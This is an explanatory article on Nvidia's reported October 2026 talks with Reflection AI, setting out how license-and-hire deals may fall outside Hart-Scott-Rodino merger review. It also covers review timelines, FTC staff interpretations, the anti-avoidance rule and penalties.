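# License-and-hire deals and antitrust review: Nvidia's talks with Reflection AI

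## What did the October 2026 reports say about Nvidia and Reflection AI?

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that the chip maker Nvidia was in early talks with the AI developer Reflection AI, and that an agreement could take several forms, including a license-and-hire deal. In such a deal, a large company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company, which continues to exist legally with whatever staff and business it has left. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have all made roughly similar deals with AI startups. The report renewed the question of whether these deals count as acquisitions. Merger review, in which government agencies examine whether a deal would harm competition, mostly starts when one company buys another's shares or assets, and it is debatable whether a license-and-hire deal involves such a purchase.

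News coverage usually calls this an "acqui-hire", which is a slightly unfortunate word because it originally meant that a big company bought a small one outright, mainly to get its employees. In the 2026 coverage, it usually means a license-and-hire deal, which is meant to avoid such a purchase. If the license is exclusive, only the licensee may use the technology, and sometimes even the owner may not. A non-exclusive license leaves the owner free to keep using the technology and to license it to others.

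### The two companies

Nvidia designs the chips on which much of the AI industry trains and runs its models. It also invests in AI companies, often ones that buy its chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Nvidia, "the dominant maker of artificial intelligence chips", bought another $2 billion of stock in CoreWeave, a cloud computing firm and key customer. Bloomberg counted the purchase among the "circular financing deals" that have lifted the valuations of AI companies. Roughly, these are deals in which a supplier invests in a customer, which then spends the money on the supplier's products.

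In the year before the Reflection talks, Nvidia had agreed to both license-and-hire deals and an outright purchase. In December 2025 it licensed technology from the chip startup Groq and hired its chief executive, a deal that the Justice Department is now investigating. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay Poolside, another AI developer, $6 billion to license its model-building software and hire 109 of its staff; a letter about the deal said it was not an acquisition. On September 3, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about $12.9 billion.

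Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former Google DeepMind researchers, founded Reflection AI in 2024, and its first products were tools that automate software development. On October 5, 2026, five days before the Financial Times story, the company announced its first open-weight model, Beam. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Laskin, the chief executive, argued for this approach by saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

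Beam has 501 billion parameters, or weights, and a mixture-of-experts design, so only part of the network processes any given piece of text. Reflection is pitching it for coding and for agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. It competes with cheaper Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, and the Trump administration hopes Reflection will become an American rival to them, according to the Financial Times.

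### What the Financial Times and Bloomberg reported

The Financial Times published its story on Saturday, October 10, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter. Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026) relayed the main points the same day. The talks were at an early stage and could lead to an agreement in the coming weeks or fall apart.

The story gave four possible ingredients of a deal:

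- Nvidia could buy Reflection outright.
- It could hire Reflection's staff and license its technology, leaving the company itself unbought.
- It could raise the stake it already holds.
- It could supply the startup with more chips.

The reported options would affect Reflection very differently. An outright purchase would end its independence. After a license-and-hire deal, the company would still formally exist, though perhaps without the people who built Beam. If Nvidia took a larger stake, Laskin and Antonoglou would still run the same company, with more of Nvidia's money in it. A chip contract need not affect ownership. The options can also overlap. *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* (Riley, 2026) describes a larger stake "possibly alongside" a bigger supply of chips and computing power. None of the accounts ranks a purchase as the most likely outcome,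 though some headlines led with it.

*Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a narrower Bloomberg report that Nvidia was in talks to increase its investment in Reflection or offer it computing power. Bloomberg's source, one person familiar with the matter, said the discussions were early and the two sides had not agreed terms.

The Financial Times and Bloomberg both reported that Nvidia and Reflection were in talks and that the options included more money or more computing power. Only the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that a purchase or a license-and-hire deal was also an option, and nothing else public in October supported this. That is some reason for caution about those two options, though probably not a strong one, because Bloomberg's source may have known, or chosen to describe, only part of the talks. The agreement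 between the two papers is also weaker corroboration than it looks, because Bloomberg's one source could also have spoken to the Financial Times.

No other outlet independently confirmed the talks. Reuters wrote that it "could not immediately verify the report", and that neither company had immediately responded to requests for comment outside regular business hours. Because it was a Saturday, the lack of a response is little evidence either way. Two days later, Constantin wrote on the technology site The Next Web that the site had not independently verified the story. The coverage therefore establishes only that two newspapers, with separate bylines and unnamed sources, reported early talks, and that the companies had neither confirmed nor denied them.

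The October 2026 reports omit details that matter at least as much to the antitrust question as those they include. None gives a price for a purchase or a license. They do not say whether a license would be exclusive, or whether it would cover Beam, the software Reflection used to build Beam, or everything the company owns. They also do not say how many staff would leave, whether the founders would be among them, what the remaining company would do, or how its investors would get paid. Much of this may not have been decided, if Bloomberg's source was right that the two sides had agreed no terms.

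### Who said that the structure could avoid a review

Reuters, citing the Financial Times, describes the license-and-hire option as "potentially avoiding a lengthy regulatory review." None of the outlets that relayed the claim attributes it to Nvidia, Reflection or any named lawyer or official, and it is not clear whether the Financial Times's sources made the point or its reporters added it as background.

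The claim then changed slightly with each retelling. Constantin writes that the route "could avoid" a lengthy review. Riley attributes to the Financial Times the much more confident claim that it "would likely avoid" one. Kitson (2026), in *Nvidia may be negotiating the full acquisition of start-up Reflection AI*, introduces the option with the phrase "in order to potentially bypass lengthy supervisory procedures", which turns a possible effect of the structure into the reason for choosing it. No source in the coverage supports that motive. Neither company has publicly said that it wants a license-and-hire deal, let alone that it wants one to avoid regulatory review.

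Choosing to hire and license rather than buy does not by itself reveal Nvidia's motive, so the reasons given here are guesses. Nvidia has an obvious reason to like a quicker route, since it called off its $66 billion purchase of the chip design firm Arm after an 18-month regulatory process, as Sisco and Nellis describe in *Nvidia Disarmed*. It might also want the research team and have little use for the rest of the business. Or it might not want Reflection's bills, which include $150 million a month to SpaceX for computing capacity through 2029, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. A buyer of the whole company would ordinarily take on a contract like that, but a licensee would not unless it agreed to.

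The phrase "regulatory review" is also vague, because the accounts of the story do not name a regulator or a country. The rules on which deals need approval differ between the United States, Britain and the European Union, so a structure that avoids a filing in one may still require one in another.

### Nvidia's stake and Reflection's valuation

Nvidia had already invested $800 million in Reflection, according to the Financial Times. Riley adds that Nvidia led the startup's $2 billion funding round in October 2025, which presumably accounts for much of the $800 million.

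The size of the stake Nvidia bought with that money is not public. It depends on Reflection's valuation when Nvidia invested, and that valuation has changed very quickly. If Nvidia had invested the whole $800 million at the $8 billion valuation of the October 2025 round, it would have owned about a tenth of the company before later investors diluted its stake. At a valuation of $25 billion, the same sum would buy about 3%. These figures only illustrate the range, but they suggest that Nvidia is a minority investor with a significant interest rather than the effective owner. Nvidia could also have influence beyond its shares, but the reports do not mention whether it has a board seat or any special rights.

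Investors valued Reflection at $545 million in about March 2025. By that September, the company was trying to raise around $1 billion at a valuation of $4.5 billion to $5.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $5.5 billion valuation as AI runs hot* (2025), which cited the Financial Times. A month later it raised twice as much, at a valuation of $8 billion. In March 2026 it was in talks to raise another $2.5 billion at a valuation of $25 billion, according to Poddar's *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI eyes $25B in massive funding showdown* (2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Earlier expectations had been for a valuation above $20 billion. At $25 billion, Reflection would be worth roughly 46 times as much as a year earlier, though it had yet to announce its first open-weight model.

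The $25 billion is a pre-money valuation, which excludes the new investment. If the round closed on the terms the Journal described, Reflection would have been worth $27.5 billion with the new cash included.

Accounts conflict on whether Reflection closed its funding round at a $25 billion valuation, though both cite what Laskin told the television network CNBC in April 2026. Reuters reported him as saying that the startup "was raising fresh capital" at that valuation, which suggests the round was still open. According to Riley, he said the round had closed. No announcement from Reflection or its investors turned up to settle the matter. The safest reading is that Reflection sought the $25 billion valuation in the spring of 2026 and may well have got it. Later articles that call this the company's last valuation do not help much, since they could be repeating either account.

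If investors did buy shares at a $25 billion valuation in the spring, that would be a natural benchmark for Reflection AI's worth, and buying the company at that price would cost Nvidia almost twice what it agreed to pay for Hugging Face. If the round never closed, $25 billion is an asking price. Either way, the valuation doesn't establish what Nvidia would pay for a license and a team, because a license fee need not follow the value of the company's shares.

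### What has happened since

The Financial Times wrote of a possible agreement "in the coming weeks". Eight weeks later, on December 5, 2026, there was no news of a signed deal or of the talks breaking down. The latest item to mention the talks appears to be a short blog post from November 30, *NVIDIA reportedly in talks for a bigger Reflection AI deal* (Mark, 2026). It links to a Bloomberg story from October 12 and repeats the list of options, but adds no new reporting. Mark acknowledges how little there is to go on ("Could be big, could be nothing") and asks whether regulators would allow a deal after Nvidia's failed bid for Arm.

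Two months without news could mean that negotiations are slow, that the companies have reached a deal but not announced it, or that the talks have lapsed. A larger chip order or a modest new investment might also attract far less attention than a takeover. Until one of the companies comments or new reporting appears, a license-and-hire deal between Nvidia and Reflection remains only one of the options that a single newspaper described in its account of early talks.

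## How long does antitrust review of an ordinary purchase take?

Most large US acquisitions get through antitrust review in about a month. Roughly one in fifty drew a full investigation in fiscal 2025, and the full investigations that ended in the first half of 2026 had taken about nine months on average. So whether a purchase of Reflection would face the "lengthy regulatory review" described in the Financial Times story depends mostly on whether it drew a full investigation. Judging by Nvidia's earlier large purchases, it probably would.

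### From signing to closing

Review usually starts after the two companies sign an agreement. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires the parties to a large acquisition to report it to both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), and then wait before they close. Congress wanted the agencies to look at deals beforehand because merged companies are hard to separate. Supporters of the law compared separating them to "trying to unscramble an omelet", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

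Buyer and seller each file a form about the deal and their own businesses. The FTC has estimated that preparing the form takes 37 hours on average. The FTC introduced a longer form in February 2025, but a federal court struck it down a year later, and the agencies now accept the old one. If the deal needs a closer look, the FTC and the DOJ agree on which of them will investigate.

The filing starts a waiting period, normally 30 days but 15 for a bankruptcy sale or a cash tender offer (in which the buyer offers shareholders cash for their shares). If the agencies do nothing, the parties may close the deal when the period ends. The parties can also ask for early termination, which lets them close sooner if the agencies grant it. The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021 and brought it back in 2025. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, they granted 265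 of 911 requests, up from 3 of 858 the year before, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

An agency that still has questions near the end of the 30 days can issue a second request, a demand for more documents and data. The parties then can't close until both have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. Sometimes the buyer tries to avoid a second request by withdrawing and resubmitting its filing, which gives the agency another 30 days to decide.

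The law firm King & Spalding estimates that complying takes three to six months or more. The legal fees can run to millions of dollars, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*.

Few deals draw a second request. In fiscal 2025 the agencies issued 41, out of 1,944 transactions that could have drawn one, or 2.1%. Over the previous nine years the share stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. Very large deals are much more likely to draw one. Of the 19 transactions above $10 billion, 4 did, compared with 16 of the 599 between $1 billion and $10 billion. Nineteen deals are too few to give a reliable percentage, but a purchase of Reflection at around $25 billion would belong in that group. Size is presumably also a proxy for things the agencies care about more, such as whether the buyer and the target compete, or whether the buyer could use the target against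 its rivals.

When the second waiting period ends, the agency can let the deal close, negotiate a settlement (often the sale of part of a business) or ask a court to block it. Of the 16 publicly disclosed investigations that ended in the first half of 2026, 14 left the parties free to close, half of them after a settlement, according to the law firm Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026). The parties abandoned the other two deals. None of the 16 ended in a lawsuit, but on December 2, 2026, the FTC and several states sued to block the $5.5 billion purchase of UniFirst by Cintas, a rival uniform supplier. The two companies had certified their compliance with the second requests two months earlier, according to Robinson's *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (2026).

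### How long a full investigation lasts

The two statutory waiting periods make up only a small part of the time a full investigation takes. Akin has the best available figures on the total. They cover second-request investigations that the agencies or the companies have disclosed, and they seem to count from the deal's announcement or signing.

Before 2015, antitrust investigations regularly averaged under eight months. The average was above 12 months for most of 2025 and peaked at 13.1 months in the third quarter. It fell to 9.1 months for investigations that ended in the first half of 2026, with the DOJ (8.0 months) now faster than the FTC (10.4 months).

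The 2026 figures rest on so few cases that one or two slow ones could shift them noticeably. They also cover only the time until the agency decides whether to sue, so a deal that ends up in court takes longer. Akin gives the Trump administration much of the credit for the drop. But it also says that long cases inherited from the Biden administration raised the 2025 averages, so some of the drop would probably have come anyway as that backlog cleared.

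The steps add up to roughly nine months. The parties take a few weeks to prepare the filing, wait a month, and spend three to six months complying with the agency's demands. They then usually wait another two or three months under a timing agreement, a contract in which the merging companies agree to delay closing for longer than the law requires. In return, the agency accepts some limits on its demands and commits to a schedule.

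### What the Justice Department changed in July 2026

On July 23, 2026, the Justice Department announced a return to "targeted" second requests and published a new model timing agreement. The companies can now start by submitting the documents and data that the department thinks are most likely to settle its concerns. The department may then close the investigation, narrow the second request or insist on full compliance.

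Steptoe's *A First and a Half Request* compares the new model with the previous one, from 2022. Once both companies have handed over the priority material, the DOJ offers them a meeting with its leadership within 21 days. It then has 14 days to tell them what it will do. In the best case, the companies get their answer five weeks after handing over that material and never have to produce the rest. For companies that comply with the full request, the promised wait afterward falls from 90 days to 60. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Revives Expedited Second Request Review* still calls this commitment "extended", presumably because the law requires only 30 days.

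Companies that sign the new model and comply in full are certain to save about a month. The early exit could save several months, but it isn't guaranteed. Steptoe notes that the model sets no deadline for the priority production, that the clock starts only when the slower company has finished, and that the DOJ alone decides which issues come first. The firm expects the early exit to suit deals that depend on one discrete question. A purchase by Nvidia may be a poor fit, since the DOJ has been looking into the company's deals, investments and sales practices for years.

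The changes don't affect the initial 30 days, and they don't bind the FTC. Akin reports, though, that the FTC has been using its own "quick look" process more often. The changes also came too late to explain the shorter investigations of early 2026.

### How Nvidia's own purchases went

Nvidia has taken two large purchases through merger review to the end, and a third is under way.

| Company | Price when agreed | Agreed | Outcome | Time taken |
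|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | $6.9 billion | March 2019 | Completed April 2020 | 13 months |
| Arm | $40 billion | September 2020 | Abandoned February 2022 | 17 months |
| Hugging Face | $12.93 billion | September 2026 | Pending; Nvidia expects to close in the first half of 2027 | 4 to 10 months, if on schedule |

Both completed reviews were unusually long, though US officials were not the only cause. China gave the last approval for the purchase of Mellanox, a maker of data center networking equipment, days before the deal closed. The European Union had cleared it four months earlier. Average US review times can therefore understate how long a global deal takes.

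With Arm, the FTC sued in December 2021, almost 15 months after the announcement, and by then Britain and the European Union had opened in-depth investigations too. Nvidia gave up two months later. Arm's owner, SoftBank, kept the $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance. (The $66 billion often quoted for this deal reflects the rise in Nvidia's share price, since Nvidia was paying largely in shares.)

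The Arm deal is a weak guide to Reflection in one respect, because few companies can depend on Beam yet. Nearly every large chip company, including Nvidia's rivals, licenses Arm's designs, and their dependence on Arm was central to the FTC's case.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is the closest comparison in time, and its review is still open. Coverage of the announcement, such as Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026), included an expected closing date. That schedule leaves enough time for a full investigation of average length, so Nvidia may well have planned for one, although foreign approvals could also explain it.

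On October 28, Reuters reported that DOJ officials were asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals. Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The DOJ and Nvidia declined to comment. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). The DOJ has also looked at purchases Nvidia has already completed, including that of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers (鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*).

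No second request had become public by October 29. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, takes this to mean that the DOJ was still only asking questions and not yet trying to block or reshape the deal. That may be right, but the lack of news is weak evidence, because the agencies generally can't disclose HSR filings and word of a second request usually comes from the companies, sometimes late. If Nvidia filed soon after signing, the first 30 days would have ended in October. By the end of that month, it could have received a second request or withdrawn its filing and refiled, or it might have filed late in the first place. The public accounts, the latest of which seem to be from the end of October, don't show which happened.

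### What a long wait would cost an AI startup

While a review is open, the buyer can't run the company it has agreed to buy. Lawyers call a breach of this rule "gun jumping." In one recent case, the oil producer EP Energy let its buyers, XCL and Verdun, take over significant parts of its daily operations before their $1.4 billion deal closed. The three companies agreed to pay a $5.6 million penalty, according to the FTC and DOJ. During a review, Nvidia could keep selling chips to Reflection, as it does to other customers, but it could not tell Laskin's team what to train next.

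The wait matters more for an AI developer than for a chain of gas stations, because much of what the buyer is paying for may lose its value during the review. If Nvidia had signed an agreement to buy Reflection in October 2026, when Reflection announced Beam, and the review had taken nine months, Nvidia would have got control in July 2027. By then, Beam's competitors would probably have released newer models. Reflection could train a successor in the meantime, but it would have to decide on one and pay for it on its own. Its SpaceX bill alone would be about $1.35 billion over those nine months.

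The researchers might not wait either. Rival labs can make them offers at any time, and a pending sale leaves them unsure whom they will be working for. Nvidia evidently takes this risk seriously. According to 方, $11.9 billion of the Hugging Face price goes to shareholders and up to $1 billion is equity meant to keep staff. In a license-and-hire deal that needed no filing, the staff could start at Nvidia as soon as they signed their contracts.

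### Why buy Hugging Face outright and not Reflection?

Nvidia has not publicly explained why it would choose a different structure for Reflection. It may not choose one, since an outright purchase was also among the reported options.

Nvidia's statements about Hugging Face suggest one possible reason. Nvidia wants to expand from chips into AI software and distribution, and Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and has over 18 million developers as users. Nvidia would not get those users by hiring the engineers and licensing the code, so it more or less has to buy the company. If it mainly wants Reflection's researchers and technology, it does not need to buy Reflection, though no source close to the talks has offered this explanation.

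The Hugging Face deal is also some evidence against the idea that Nvidia avoids merger review whenever it can. Four and a half years after its attempt to buy Arm failed, Nvidia signed up for a review that it expected to last into 2027. It could still have decided against a second long review at the same time. News of the DOJ's questions came out 18 days after the Financial Times story, so it can't have prompted the license-and-hire option, though Nvidia may have heard from the DOJ earlier.

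## Why might hiring staff and licensing technology not need to be reported?

The HSR Act covers acquisitions of voting securities, of assets, or of control of a business that isn't a corporation. FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive license is not an asset, and they have said the same about paying a rival to release its employees. A deal that combines the two can therefore cost billions of dollars and still need no filing. A filing might still be required if the parts together amount to a business, or if the parties structured the deal this way to avoid filing, which an FTC rule forbids.

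### What the Act covers

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, no one may "acquire, directly or indirectly, any voting securities or assets of any other person" above a certain size without filing and waiting. Voting securities are, roughly, shares that let their holder vote for directors. The statute defines that term but not "assets", so most of the argument about license-and-hire deals is about what an asset is. An interest in a partnership or limited liability company counts only if it gives the buyer control, which generally means a right to at least half of the profits.

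The FTC adjusts the size thresholds every year. Since February 17, 2026, the lowest has been $133.9 million, according to the Federal Register (2026). Between that figure and $535.5 million, the parties must file only if they are also big enough (roughly, one has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million). Above $535.5 million, the parties' size doesn't matter. A deal's size is based on everything the buyer would hold afterward, so shares it already owns count toward the total.

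Most US deals are too small to report or fall outside the Act for some other reason. The Congressional Research Service cites an FTC analysis suggesting that reportable deals make up 15% to 20% of the total. A license fee in the billions is large enough to report, so whether the parties must file depends on what the fee buys.

### The license

An exclusive license is an asset. When the FTC adopted a rule on drug patents, it explained in the Federal Register (2013) that taking an exclusive license is "substantively the same as buying the patent", because the licensee can then shut out everyone else, including the owner. The rule applies only to the pharmaceutical industry, but the FTC added that exclusive patent licenses in other industries might still need to be reported. Its staff had already applied the same reasoning to trademarks in an answer published by the FTC (2007).

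An exclusive license counts as an asset transfer even if it is short or narrow. In an email exchange published by the FTC (2005), a lawyer asked about an exclusive license that was limited in duration and covered only two categories of products. Staff replied that such a license was still the transfer of an asset.

The same exchange shows that a license can count as non-exclusive even if the owner keeps very few rights. The agreement barred the owner from licensing anyone else, and the owner had no plans to make the products itself. Staff still called the license non-exclusive because the owner was allowed to make them. They gave the same answer when the lawyer added that the owner would have to pay the licensee a fee for making them. In another letter, FTC staff agreed that a license wasn't exclusive because the owner had kept a right to sell to clubs, even though the parties didn't expect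 the owner to use it.

On that reasoning, Nvidia could take a non-exclusive license to the software behind Beam without reporting it, as long as Reflection kept the legal right to use the software, even if it had few people left who could do so. Under the stricter rule for drug patents, a company has still transferred an asset if it keeps only the right to manufacture for the licensee or to help it develop and market the product. So the FTC can disregard such retained rights, but so far it has written a rule to do so only for drug patents.

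### The staff

Lawyers have long assumed that hiring someone doesn't count as acquiring an asset. In a letter published by the FTC (1995), a lawyer excluded staff bonuses and non-compete agreements from the price of a deal, citing the American Bar Association's manual on merger filings. Under the manual, a contract for future work does not by itself involve acquiring an asset. The FTC's record shows no reply, so the letter is better evidence of lawyers' views than of the agency's practice.

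A letter published by the FTC (2002) describes a proposed deal much like a license-and-hire deal. A professional services firm wanted to hire a number of partners from a competitor. It would pay the competitor to waive the partners' non-compete agreements, take non-exclusive licenses to its software, and perhaps take over some of its leases. The payments for the waivers might exceed $50 million, then the reporting threshold. Staff agreed that the waivers were not assets and that the firms did not have to file.

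The letter has weaknesses as a precedent. The lawyer asked only whether the waiver payments counted toward the threshold, not whether the partners, software and leases together made up a business. The competitor also presumably kept operating with its other partners, whereas a startup may lose nearly all its key people. Another FTC letter, about the manager of a medical center, treated a $20 million payment for a non-compete agreement the same way, but with the note "if not coupled with the transfer of assets".

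Researchers usually owe their employer confidentiality too, and a buyer would want the startup to waive it so that the researchers can use what they know. The 2002 letter doesn't cover this. By analogy, a company that waives confidentiality only gives up a right to sue. But trade secrets are a kind of property, and a waiver that let the buyer use all of them would look more like a transfer of know-how. The parties could probably solve this by including the same know-how in the non-exclusive license, since the startup would then keep the right to use it.

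### The startup's investors

How antitrust review treats money that ends up with investors depends on what the buyer gets in exchange. If Nvidia bought the investors' shares, it would be acquiring voting securities. If it paid Reflection a license fee and Reflection passed the money on as a dividend, the investors would keep their shares and Nvidia would acquire none.

A payout close to the value of the whole company would still suggest the "fee" was really a purchase price. FTC staff used to say that special dividends could never count as a device to avoid filing. They withdrew that guidance in 2020, as HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) notes.

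That reversal shows how much of this law rests on letters and emails from FTC staff. The FTC warns that these don't necessarily reflect the Commission's position, but lawyers rely on them because there is often little other guidance.

### The rule against avoiding a filing

Even if every part of a deal falls outside the Act, the parties could still have to file under an FTC rule, 16 CFR 801.90, which LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance* reproduces. If they use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", the agencies disregard it and apply the Act to the substance of the deal.

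In one of the rule's examples, the owner of a chain of twenty hardware stores sells them to one buyer under five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each sale is below the example's $50 million threshold, but the rule treats them as one $60 million sale.

#### What counts as a purpose to avoid

FTC staff explained in 2019 that they judge the purpose of a deal's structure by identifying the benefit that led the parties to choose it, then asking whether that benefit came from avoiding or delaying the filing. A legitimate business reason is not enough. A tax benefit unrelated to the filing would be fine, even if the structure also avoided the filing.

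The staff were writing about Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical equipment business. In March 2016 Toshiba needed to book the proceeds before its fiscal year ended on the 31st, which left no time for a merger review. So Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single nonvoting share, and a specially created company held the voting shares. Canon then filed, got clearance, and exercised its options that December. The staff wrote that Toshiba's hurry may have been legitimate, but that it got its money before the review only because the filing was late. Canon and Toshiba paid $2.5 million each to settle.

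Under this test, some of Nvidia's possible motives would be much easier to defend than others. If Nvidia chose to license and hire to avoid taking on Reflection's SpaceX contract, that benefit would have nothing to do with the HSR Act. Speed is harder to defend. One speaker on a panel summarized in Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets* called it the primary business reason for these deals. Some of that speed comes from having less to negotiate, but some comes from not having to wait for the agencies, which is much the same benefit that Toshiba got.

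Kitson's retelling of the Financial Times story, with its "in order to", therefore attributes to Nvidia the purpose that the rule prohibits.

#### Why a case would be hard to win

Companies usually have several reasons for structuring a deal as they do, and the agency would have to use their documents to show which one was decisive. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* advises clients to consider documenting a decision not to report, so an investigator might find a carefully written memo giving reasons other than avoiding the reporting requirement.

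Even if a buyer admits that it structured a deal to avoid filing, the agency must also show that the deal is in substance a reportable acquisition. HSF Kramer gives the example of a buyer that openly sets its price just below the threshold for this reason. The acquisition is still too small to report.

In the Canon case the substance was easier to see, because Canon had paid the full price and carried all the risk. The company holding the voting shares stood to gain or lose nothing from the business. It "existed precisely to be bought out", according to the complaint quoted in Hogan Lovells' *"Devices for avoidance" don't avoid HSR*. Similarly, in the 1980s several investors had banks buy shares for them to keep their own holdings below the reporting threshold. One of them, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000 in 1988.

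HSF Kramer's lawyers looked for the same signs in license-and-hire deals and found none. Nobody holds shares on the buyer's behalf, and the buyer doesn't later acquire the remaining company. They conclude that the rule shouldn't normally apply, but could if the startup dissolves after granting the license, because a "non-exclusive" license would then be exclusive in practice.

That account of the past cases seems right. But they all ended in settlements, so they show which deals the agencies were willing to challenge, not which challenges a court would uphold. A law firm that advises buyers also has some reason to read those cases narrowly.

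### What a missed filing costs

Companies that fail to make a required filing can owe a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each day they are in violation (eCFR, *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*, 2025). The maximum normally rises with inflation each year, but it did not in 2026 because a government shutdown had kept officials from producing the inflation figure needed to calculate the increase (Vought, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, 2026).

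At $53,088 a day, the maximum penalty is about $1.6 million after 30 days, $9.6 million after 180 days and $19.4 million after a year. The buyer and the startup can each owe that much, or about $38.8 million in total after a year, and the Act also allows penalties against their officers and directors.

A year's maximum penalty for the buyer would be about 0.4% of the price of a $5 billion license, a small sum for a company the size of Nvidia. A court can also order the parties to comply and grant other relief, which could well matter more to them than the penalty. The agencies can challenge a harmful deal under Section 7 of the Clayton Act whether or not the parties had to report it.

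### The same startup under four kinds of deal

To see how much a deal's form matters, suppose a large chip maker is dealing with an AI startup, a corporation worth $10 billion. The chip maker already holds 4% of the startup's voting shares, worth $400 million. These figures are invented.

| Deal | Terms | What counts toward the threshold | Must they file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | $9.6 billion for the other 96% of the shares | $10 billion in shares | Yes |
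| License and hiring | $5 billion for a non-exclusive license, $1 billion in pay for 100 staff, $200 million to waive non-competes | Nothing, on the staff's published views | Probably not |
| Larger stake | $500 million for another 5% of the voting shares | $900 million in shares | Yes, unless the investment exemption applies |
| Chip supply | $3 billion of chips, sold to the startup for cash | Nothing | No |

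For the full purchase, the chip maker would have to pay a $2.46 million filing fee and wait at least the usual 30 days. Under the license and hiring deal, it would spend $6.2 billion, get the people and the technology, and probably not have to file. If the license were exclusive, though, the $5 billion would be the price of an asset, and the parties would have to file.

The chip contract is the simplest case. The Act exempts goods that a company buys in the ordinary course of business, and the chip maker receives only money from the startup. That would change if the startup paid in shares.

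#### Shares held only as an investment

The larger stake would bring Nvidia's holding to 9%, worth $900 million. That is far above the threshold, but the Act exempts voting shares acquired "solely for the purpose of investment", as long as the buyer ends up with no more than 10% of the company. Paul, Weiss (2026) describe this "passive investor" exemption as one of the most widely used among investors.

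The chip maker might not qualify for the exemption for passive investments. It supplies the startup, and it may well want a say in what the startup builds and whose chips it uses. A board seat would be especially hard to reconcile with a passive investment. The agencies are also considering whether to state explicitly that investors who use their shares to influence a company's competitive decisions can't use the exemption. If the chip maker held 10.1%, it would have to file whatever its intentions.

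Nvidia's actual stake in Reflection raises the same question. Nvidia paid $800 million for it, several times the threshold. The public can't tell whether Nvidia filed, used the exemption, or held securities that didn't need a filing yet. If the stake is between 3% and 10%, as Reflection's valuations suggest, a big enough new investment would take Nvidia past the limit.

#### Securities that convert into shares later

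Nvidia could also put its $500 million into convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. The Act's definition of voting securities includes ones that carry a vote only "upon conversion", but the parties generally don't have to file until the holder converts them, as the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) acknowledges. The agencies complain there that by then they are reviewing a deal that has already happened. The delay doesn't apply to preferred stock that can already vote.

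The delay has limits too. In 2025 the drug maker Novo Nordisk offered to pay $6 billion up front for convertible stock in Metsera, a developer of obesity drugs. Metsera's shareholders would have received the cash before any filing. In a letter quoted by HSF Kramer, the FTC told both companies' lawyers that the plan resembled Canon's and warned, "Firms cannot evade HSR review by disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps." Pfizer, which had filed and received clearance, bought Metsera instead.

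### Is a team plus a license a business?

The companies that make these deals can argue that the buyer acquires nothing the Act covers. The clearest statement of this view is in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2026), a trade group's submission to the agencies. The argument is that the startup still owns its technology after the deal, can license it to the buyer's competitors, and hasn't come under anyone's control. On this view, employees and non-exclusive licenses also aren't assets, and if neither the hiring nor the licensing needs a filing on its own, the two together don't need one either.

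Some of CCIA's support for this is weak. For the last point, it cites staff interpretations from 2008 and 2020, but by its own description the first concerned a combination of two licenses and the second affirmed the first. Neither involved a license together with most of a company's staff. CCIA also relies on a line in the Clayton Act that says labor is not a commodity or article of commerce. Congress wrote that line in 1914 to protect unions from antitrust suits, so it isn't much help in deciding what counts as an asset in a merger filing.

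CCIA's practical argument is better. Companies have to know before closing whether they must file. If the test were whether a deal "functionally resembles" an acquisition, they would have to predict how the startup would do without the people who left, and they could face daily penalties if the agencies later disagreed.

The opposing view is that the buyer has acquired a working business, and that a business is an asset however many contracts the parties use to transfer it. The buyer gets the team, the right to use what the team built, and a promise that the startup won't sue, so it can in effect continue the startup's work without a break.

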